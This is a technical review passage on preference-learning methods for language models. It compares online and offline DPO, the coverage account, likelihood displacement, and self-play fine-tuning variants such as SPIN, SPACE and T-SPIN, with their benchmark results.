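Swamy and colleagues tested whether summaries are easier to judge than to write by using reward models of different sizes to pick the best of up to 25 summaries. A 1.4B reward model chose among a 6.9B model's summaries nearly as well as a 6.9B reward model did, and the larger reward model was no better at choosing among a 1.4B model's summaries. Using a larger language model to write the summaries did improve the results.

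This is consistent with a simple reward, but a shortage of labels could produce the same pattern. If 93,000 noisy comparisons limit how much a reward model can learn, a larger model would gain little even if the true reward were very complex. Moreover, a pretrained network with 1.4 billion parameters is not a simple function.

Swamy and colleagues also predicted that online training would lose its advantage on tasks where checking is about as hard as writing. They tested this on two summarization tasks. In the first, the model wrote two-word summaries, which leave little to plan. Offline DPO won 21.9% of comparisons, and a further round of online DPO raised this to 23.2%. In the second, the reward was ROUGE-L, which measures how much of a summary's wording matches a human reference summary that the model isn't given. Predicting this reward perfectly would require the reference, and a model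 that had the reference could copy it. Offline DPO scored 0.354, a further online round scored 0.352, and a second offline epoch scored 0.358.

Both predictions held, but they also follow from other explanations. A reward model without access to the reference will label summaries poorly, and training on poor labels shouldn't help, regardless of whether checking a summary is easier than writing one. Shortening the responses also reduces how far the trained model can move from the responses in its training data. If one model gives each token 1.2 times the probability that another does, the probabilities they give the whole response differ by a factor of 2.5 for five tokens and nearly 16,000 for 53 tokens, the limit in the main experiments.

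The hypothesis also predicts that the gap should disappear with enough comparisons, because the data would then determine the policy even without a simple reward. Swamy and colleagues instead found a roughly constant advantage of 10 to 12 points as they varied the dataset size. They suggest that even the full dataset is far too small to determine the best policy. If so, the experiment did not include enough data to test this prediction.

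### A model that can check but not write

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) prove in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* that a policy can learn to recognise good responses without learning to write them. This contradicts the part of this account that says DPO's implicit reward generalises poorly because recognising good responses requires learning to write them. Suppose the reference model gives all correct answers together a probability of one in a billion. If training makes each of them ten times as likely and barely changes the probabilities of the wrong ones, the implicit reward ranks every correct answer above every wrong one. The model would still produce a correct answer only once in 100 million attempts.

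They confirmed this with Hamiltonian cycles, routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. Such routes are easy to check but, as far as anyone knows, hard to find in general. After Pythia-1B was trained on pairs of valid and invalid routes, its implicit reward picked the valid route on new networks 99.3% of the time, compared with 98.0% for an explicit reward model with its own output layer. However, the trained Pythia-1B generated no valid routes.

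Razin and colleagues attribute the weakness of implicit rewards to their reliance on particular words. Raising the log-probability of one response may leave the log-probability of a paraphrase unchanged or even lower it, whereas an explicit reward model uses an internal representation that the two responses may share. In tests with six language models, explicit reward models usually ranked paraphrased or translated responses better than implicit rewards did. When the subject changed to mathematics or code, implicit rewards did as well or better.

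This does not contradict Theorem 3.1, which concerns the search for a policy, not the accuracy of an implicit reward. But it offers a different explanation for the better generalisation that Swamy and colleagues measured, and that explanation would apply even if writing a response were no harder than checking one. It also suggests that a separate reward model can be useful without being simpler than the policy, as long as it treats similar responses as similar.

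### The coverage account

An earlier explanation concerns which responses the comparisons include. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) show in *The Importance of Online Data* that offline DPO can go wrong on responses missing from the data. Three of them also co-wrote the paper on the generation–verification gap.

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, and the reference model gives the first two 50% each and never produces the third. If judges consider the first two equally good, DPO only trains the model to keep their probabilities equal. The DPO loss is the same for a policy that gives them 50% each as for one that gives them 5% each and puts the remaining 90% on the third response, which no judge has seen. An online method with a KL penalty would penalise the third response heavily as soon as the model generated it.

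Coverage measures how badly this can go wrong. The reference model covers a policy $\pi$ with constant $C$ if

$$\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\le C$$

for every prompt and response. Song and colleagues prove that DPO has a performance guarantee only if one constant works for every policy the model could represent. RLHF with a bounded reward needs such a constant only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference model, because its penalty keeps the model in that region. In both cases, the possible loss of performance grows in proportion to the constant and to the square root of the reward's mean squared error, but the constant for RLHF can be much smaller.

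Their remedy, Hybrid Preference Optimization (HyPO), keeps offline DPO and adds a KL penalty estimated from the model's own samples. It needs no labels for these samples and no reward model. On the same summarisation task, with GPT-4 as the judge, HyPO raised the win rate of Pythia-1.4B from 42.2% to 46.4% and reduced its KL divergence from the reference model from 44.9 to 27.1. For Pythia-2.8B, the win rate rose from 44.4% to 50.5%.

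HyPO is the clearest evidence here that a model's own samples can help without a judge. The penalty gives the samples unequal weights, so they do not cancel, and these weights pull the model back wherever it has drifted. HyPO still did worse than PPO, which Swamy and colleagues take as a sign that coverage explains only part of the online advantage.

Their results show that each account explains something the other doesn't. Coverage predicts that the online advantage will shrink when the offline data come from the model itself, as it did with the GPT-4o labels. But the SFT model wrote the summaries in both experiments, so coverage doesn't explain why online DPO added 8.4 points with the GPT-4o labels and nothing under ROUGE-L. The obvious difference is that a reward model can learn much of what GPT-4o prefers, but can't reconstruct a reference summary it has never seen.

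### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Later theory has mostly developed the coverage account. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) studies training in which the model generates new pairs in each round and a judge labels them. Each update brings the model closer to the target, so its next samples cover the target better and their labels are more informative. The number of comparisons needed to reach an error of $\varepsilon$ grows with $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$, whereas for a learner restricted to the initial model's samples it grows with $1/\varepsilon^2$. At an error of 0.01, these factors are 4.6 and 10,000.

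*Reinforcement Learning for Hierarchical Reasoning Rewards* (2026) finds a similar separation for rewards that depend on a sequence of reasoning steps. Sampling from a fixed distribution can multiply the number of reward queries by an exponential factor, while the number needed with on-policy sampling grows only polynomially. But both results assume that new labels from the true reward arrive during training. They explain why it helps to have a judge evaluate the current model's responses, but not how Swamy and colleagues' models improved when the only judge was a reward model trained on old comparisons.

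A learned reward can also reduce the need for coverage without any new samples. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) analyses a method that fits a reward model to a fixed set of comparisons and then optimises against it pessimistically, assuming low rewards where the data are thin. Its guarantee requires the data to cover only the best policy, not every policy. Both the reward model and this pessimism matter to the result.

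Other work considers language models that can't represent the best policy. According to *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025), RLHF still finds the best policy such a model can represent, while DPO can settle on a worse one and online DPO can't close the gap. This may matter for small models, but it doesn't readily explain the summarisation results, where the successful method was a form of online DPO.

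Experiments give a mixed picture. *SIMPLEMIX* (2025) found that DPO on the model's own responses did better in mathematics and coding, where answers are easy to check, while DPO on other models' responses did better in creative writing (by 2.85%) and personal recommendations (by 3.29%). This fits the generation–verification account. But the advantage of on-policy data did not grow with the length of the output, although Swamy and colleagues expect it to grow on tasks that need longer planning. (Length is only a rough measure of planning, of course.)

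*Aletheia* (2026), a study of models that judge code, found that the online algorithm GRPO beat offline DPO by 23.3 points at 1.5 billion parameters but by only 6.7 at 14 billion. The two methods differed in both loss and data, so the comparison is weak evidence about the cause of the gap. It does suggest that the size of the gap in small Pythia models may differ in larger ones.

### Training on demonstrations alone

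Swamy and colleagues suggest that their argument extends to demonstrations. If a separate scorer, like the reward model in Li and colleagues' RFT, learns a simple reward that explains the demonstrations, the search narrows to policies optimal for simple rewards. This might make better use of a small dataset than SFT does, which is a reason to take the inverse reinforcement learning methods seriously.

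*Learn from What We HAVE* (2025) cites a supporting theoretical result by Setlur and colleagues. When experts solve problems in varied ways, the shortfall in reward from imitating them shrinks no faster than $1/\sqrt n$ with $n$ examples, while the shortfall with a verifier shrinks like $1/n$. Going from 100 to 10,000 examples would cut the first by at most a factor of 10 and the second by a factor of about 100. But a verifier has to recognise good answers, and Sun and van der Schaar warned that a scorer trained on demonstrations may learn only the demonstrator's formatting. The search would then narrow to policies with the right formatting.

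SPIN and similar methods have no separate scorer, so the learner searches the full set of policies, as offline DPO does. The generation–verification gap therefore gives no reason to expect a gain from negatives that the policy scores with its own log-probabilities. This is consistent with Swamy and colleagues' proof that linear SPIN is equivalent to SFT.

Self-generated negatives have a modest role in terms of coverage, because under the logistic loss, freshly sampled negatives pull the model weakly towards the reference model, as HyPO's penalty does. A developer who wants this pull can instead add a KL penalty to SFT and set its strength directly, without marking any of the model's responses as rejected.

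## When pushing down negatives does damage

A negative term that does not cancel can make a model worse by lowering the probability of the demonstrations and moving probability to responses that are not in the training data.

### A loss that measures only a gap

The DPO loss, which SPIN shares, depends only on the difference between two log-ratios. Suppose the reference model gives the preferred response a probability of 0.4 and the rejected one 0.1. If training lowers these to 0.04 and 0.001, the preferred response goes from four times as likely as the rejected one to 40 times, and with β at 0.1 the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.58. But the two responses together now have only 4% of the probability. As in the earlier example of a response that no judge had seen, the loss does not depend on where the remaining probability goes. Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling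 Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, prove more generally that the DPO loss stays the same if the probabilities of all responses in the data are scaled down by the same factor and the remainder is distributed in any way.

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" for training that lowers both the loss and the average log-probability of preferred responses. They call it benign if the lost probability goes to responses that are just as good, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones.

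### Lowering a response that is already unlikely

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, trace part of the problem to the softmax. Suppose a model chooses among four responses, A to D, each with its own adjustable score. If D has probability 0.02, a gradient step of size one that lowers its log-probability reduces D's score by 0.98 and raises each other response's score by that response's current probability. A is the most likely response, so its score rises most. The table compares this with a step that lowers A's log-probability.

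| Response | Before | After lowering D | After lowering A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| C | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| D | 0.02 | 0.004 | 0.02 |

Pushing down D lowers its probability by less than two percentage points but raises A's by nearly 11, because B and C lose probability too. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. They prove for logistic regression that the response pushed down always loses probability and that the most likely other response always gains. The rest usually lose probability, especially if the distribution is sharply peaked or the negative was already unlikely.

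Both conditions are common when a pretrained model trains on borrowed pairs. Ren and Sutherland found that every response they tracked became less likely during DPO on such pairs, including responses similar to the preferred one. They suggest that the lost probability went to whatever output the model already made most likely, which might explain why some models start repeating phrases after preference training.

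Self-generated negatives start out safer because they consist mostly of tokens to which the model assigns high probability. But SPIN keeps the same negatives for a whole iteration, and training makes them unlikely. The logistic weight should then shrink, but at a small β it shrinks slowly. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) describes the same weakness in vision-language models, where DPO's weight often fails to suppress the gradient from easy negatives. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends the analysis to GRPO and derives a score for identifying harmful tokens before an update.

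### How the preferred response can fall

Squeezing alone does not explain why a preferred response would become less likely. If B is preferred to D in the example, the two halves of the DPO update raise B's score, lower D's and leave the other two unchanged. With a step of size one on each half, B's probability rises from 0.20 to 0.41. For it to fall, training on the pair has to change other scores as well.

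This happens in language models because responses share parameters. A token's score is the product of a vector for the context, called the hidden embedding, and a vector for the token. Suppose each vector is a single number, with 1 for "Yes", −1 for "No" and −2 for "Never". Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" increases the context's number, since −1 is greater than −2. Raising that number by 1 lowers the score of "Never" by 2 and "No" by 1, which widens the gap as intended. But it also raises the score of "Yes" by 1. If the model starts at 85% "No", 10% "Never" and 5% "Yes", raising the context's number by 2 leaves it at 24% "No", 0.4% "Never" and 76% "Yes".

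Razin and colleagues observed this in real models. They used prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement. After an epoch of SFT on the preferred answers, they ran DPO on one prompt at a time. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the tokens whose probability rose most. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but much of the lost probability went to harmless variants such as lowercase "yes".

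Kim and colleagues derive a rule that seems to conflict with these results. Under this rule, a DPO step raises a response's probability if the response wins more often than the model predicts. However, their formula includes only the response's own gradient and leaves out spillover from other responses. In their experiments, the preferred response's probability rose when they trained on a single pair, but the probabilities of many preferred responses fell when they trained on a whole dataset. They attribute these declines to similarities in meaning between responses.

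For longer responses, Razin and colleagues add up the hidden embeddings along each one. If $h^+$ and $h^-$ are the sums for the preferred and rejected responses, their similarity score is

$$\text{CHES}=h^+\cdot h^- -\|h^+\|^2.$$

Pairs with high scores contribute most to displacement. In one experiment, training Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests lowered its refusal rate on a safety benchmark from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing the high-scoring pairs prevented this and worked better than adding an SFT term to the loss.

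### Limiting the gain from a negative

Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, change the loss so that lowering the rejected response has only a limited benefit. Their method, Bounded-DPO, replaces the trained model's probability for that response with a mixture:

$$\pi_{\text{mix}}(y_l\mid x)=\lambda\,\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)+(1-\lambda)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x).$$

With λ at 0.5, the mixture can never fall below half the reference probability. In the example where the preferred response's probability falls from 0.4 to 0.04 and the rejected response's falls from 0.1 to 0.001, the bounded loss rises from 0.69 to 0.78, whereas the DPO loss falls. Cho and colleagues prove that if there is only one pair and the loss falls at every step, the preferred response keeps at least half its starting probability.

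The bound also brings training closer to SFT. The negative term starts with half the weight of the positive term, and this falls to about a thousandth of the positive term's weight once the rejected response is a thousand times less likely than before. When λ is zero, only the positive term remains.

Cho and colleagues compared their loss with DPO, with DPO plus an SFT loss, and with DPOP, which adds a penalty when the preferred response becomes less likely than under the reference model. The table shows IFEval and GSM8K scores for Qwen2.5 models.

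| Training | IFEval, 0.5B | IFEval, 7B | GSM8K, 0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT (starting point) | 23.03 | – | – |
| DPO | 25.25 | 72.73 | 27.45 |
| DPO plus SFT loss | 25.95 | 73.53 | 26.91 |
| DPOP | 26.46 | 72.46 | 29.04 |
| Bounded-DPO | 27.15 | 74.28 | 29.95 |

Bounded-DPO did best in all three columns, but each score comes from a single run. IFEval has only 541 prompts, so its scores have standard errors of about two points. The SFT row gives the model's scores before preference training, so the table does not show what further SFT would have added.

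Cho and colleagues showed the effect on probabilities more clearly in a separate run, training the small model for 100 epochs on 1% of the UltraFeedback data. DPO lowered the log-probabilities of both the preferred and rejected responses, while the other three methods raised that of the preferred response and lowered that of the rejected one. Adding the SFT loss pushed the preferred response's probability towards one and moved the model far from the reference model.

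*DPO-Shift* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) proposes another way to control the preferred response's probability. *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics Beyond Likelihood Displacement* (2026) finds that many preference losses push in the same directions and differ only in how they weight those directions. It also finds that no general mechanism yet prevents displacement in all of them.

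Weakening the negative term may also have a drawback. According to *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025), DPO's negative term restrains the positive term early in training and later shapes the model's behaviour outside the training distribution. The paper suggests that this may help DPO generalise better than SFT.

### When the two responses become alike

In self-play, the two responses in a pair become more alike as training succeeds. One prompt in the *SPACE* paper asks which song Liam Payne dedicated to his grandfather. The demonstration begins "Liam Payne dedicated the song", and after one iteration the model's answer begins "Liam Payne dedicated the track". The log-probability of the shared opening would cancel in SPIN's loss, so the loss would contrast only the rest, starting with the unimportant choice between "song" and "track". Two iterations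 later, the model's answer matches the demonstration word for word, so the pair would no longer contribute to SPIN's training.

As the model approaches the demonstrations, the pairs that still differ become mostly noise. Suppose an answer can be phrased two ways and 60% of demonstrations use the first. If the model uses it 40% of the time, the average update is twice its standard error with about 50 pairs. If the model uses it 58% of the time, that takes about 4,800 pairs. The SFT signal fades too, but SFT needs only half as many examples because it has no sampled negatives to add noise.

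Similar pairs may also be more prone to displacement, if the result for the CHES score carries over to self-play.

### Regularised SPIN

Alami and colleagues try to stabilise SPIN with a second KL penalty, which pulls the model towards the base model. With weight α on the penalty for leaving the previous model and $1-\alpha$ on the new one, the two combine into a single penalty with the reference model

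$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\propto\pi_t(y\mid x)^{\alpha}\,\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)^{1-\alpha}.$$

The loss is otherwise the same as SPIN's, so it still constrains only a gap. Alami and colleagues set α to 0.95 because values below 0.8 kept the model too close to the base model for its scores to improve much.

In theory, such a weak pull hardly affects overshoot when β is small. In the earlier calculation, the new reference model changes the error multiplier from $1-1/\beta$ to $\alpha-1/\beta$. At β = 0.1, the multiplier goes from −9 to −9.05.

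On MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation, the regularised version appeared to do better than SPIN in the humanities and sciences and about the same in mathematics and coding, but this comparison appears only in charts. Drawing negatives from all earlier models also seemed to help SPIN in writing, role-play and science. Alami and colleagues include no SFT baseline, so their results can't show whether either change makes SPIN better than SFT.

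### SPACE and separate weights

SPACE uses noise-contrastive estimation, with the previous model as the noise. For a demonstration $y$ and a sample $y'$, its loss is

$$L_{\text{SPACE}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)}\right)+\log\sigma\left(-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y'\mid x)}{\pi_t(y'\mid x)}\right)\right].$$

At the start of an iteration, both terms have weight one half, so the expected gradient is half the SFT gradient, as in Goodfellow's proof. With seven samples per demonstration, the expected gradient is seven eighths of the SFT gradient.

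Unlike SPIN, SPACE gives each response its own weight. Suppose training has lowered the demonstration's log-ratio to −5 and the sample's to −10. The table shows the weights at that point, with β = 1 for the first two losses.

| Loss | Weight for raising the demonstration | Weight for lowering the sample |
|---|---|---|
| SPIN | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| Bounded-DPO (λ = 0.5) | 0.987 | 0.00005 |
| SPACE | 0.993 | 0.00005 |

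SPIN has almost stopped training on this pair, even though the demonstration is about 150 times less likely than before. The other two losses have become nearly pure SFT and remain so until the demonstration's probability recovers. SPACE therefore prevents displacement by moving closer to SFT.

The paper argues that SPACE's loss stays meaningful even when the sample is identical to the demonstration. This is true, but the loss on such a pair is lowest when the response keeps its old probability, so training on the pair preserves the model's existing behavior instead of correcting it.

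When Mistral-7B was trained with SPACE, the demonstrations' log-ratios rose during the first iteration and stayed near zero in the next two, while the samples' log-ratios fell in all three. Benchmark scores kept improving, so the later gains don't seem to come from making the training demonstrations more likely.

The paper also compares SPACE with self-play versions of two other preference losses, IPO and SimPO. IPO uses a squared error instead of the logistic loss, and SimPO drops the reference model and divides log-probabilities by response length. The table shows averages over ten benchmarks for zephyr-7b-sft-full, which started at 44.88.

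| Method | After one iteration | Best iteration | After five iterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play IPO | 46.22 | 46.70 | 44.76 |
| Self-play SimPO | 45.54 | 45.80 | 44.76 |
| SPIN | 46.69 | 48.25 | 47.26 |
| SPACE | 47.42 | 49.00 | 49.00 |

SPACE finished 1.7 points ahead of SPIN. A developer who stopped SPIN at its best iteration would have reduced the difference to 0.75.

### T-SPIN and earlier outputs

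T-SPIN, the method from Wang and colleagues, adds a response $y_0$ from the initial model to each pair. With the logistic loss $\ell(z)=-\log\sigma(z)$, the scale they use in their main experiments gives

$$L_{\text{T-SPIN}}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\ell\big(\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_\theta(y'\mid x)\big)+\gamma\,\ell\big(\log\pi_\theta(y'\mid x)-\log\pi_\theta(y_0\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

The weight γ is 0.1, except in the first iteration, when $y'$ and $y_0$ come from the same model and γ is zero. No judge checks whether the latest model's response is better than the initial model's.

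T-SPIN still constrains only the gaps between responses, so a model could satisfy it while making all three less likely. In Wang and colleagues' run, the demonstrations remained more likely than the latest samples on average. Under SPIN, nearly half of the examples had the mismatch between implicit reward and probability that they object to. But if a model matched the data exactly, the demonstration would be less likely than the sample in about half of the pairs where their probabilities differ. T-SPIN's persistent gap is therefore a sign that the model does not match the data.

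The table shows averages over a slightly different set of ten benchmarks, on which the same Zephyr model started at 38.56.

| Iteration | SPIN | T-SPIN without $y_0$ | T-SPIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.07 | 39.75 | 39.75 |
| 2 | 39.84 | 39.45 | 42.56 |
| 3 | 41.14 | 41.63 | 42.79 |
| 4 | 40.92 | 41.64 | 43.23 |
| 5 | 40.62 | 41.79 | 43.47 |

The extra comparison helped most in the second iteration, raising IFEval from 10.5 to 27.0 and GSM8K from 29.9 to 40.6. By the fifth iteration, its advantage had shrunk to 1.7 points. T-SPIN is the only one of the three self-play remedies that adds a new comparison, and these results suggest that the comparison helps even though it contains no new judgments about quality.

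### SFT on the same demonstrations

Of the three self-play papers, only the one by Wang and colleagues reports SFT on the same number of demonstrations as self-play. With 50,000 demonstrations, two epochs of SFT scored 40.65, compared with 42.56 for two iterations of T-SPIN and 39.84 for two iterations of SPIN. SFT on all 200,000 demonstrations scored 42.01. *SPACE* compares its method only with SFT on larger sets, from 100,000 demonstrations to two copies of the full 200,000. Neither paper reports tuning the SFT runs.

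These results also cast doubt on the SFT baseline in the original SPIN paper, where another epoch of SFT slightly lowered the Zephyr model's GSM8K score. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, SFT on the full dataset raised it from 25.9 to 42.3, a higher score than any iteration of SPIN or T-SPIN achieved.

On the seven benchmarks other than IFEval that both papers report for Zephyr, SPACE and T-SPIN both average 51.4 after five iterations, and SFT on the full dataset averages 51.2, up from about 48.8. T-SPIN's overall lead over SFT comes mostly from IFEval, where it scored 31.1 and SFT scored 19.3. SFT used four times as many demonstrations to get this close, which supports the claim that self-play uses scarce data efficiently. But a tuned SFT run on the 50,000 demonstrations used for self-play might also have come close.
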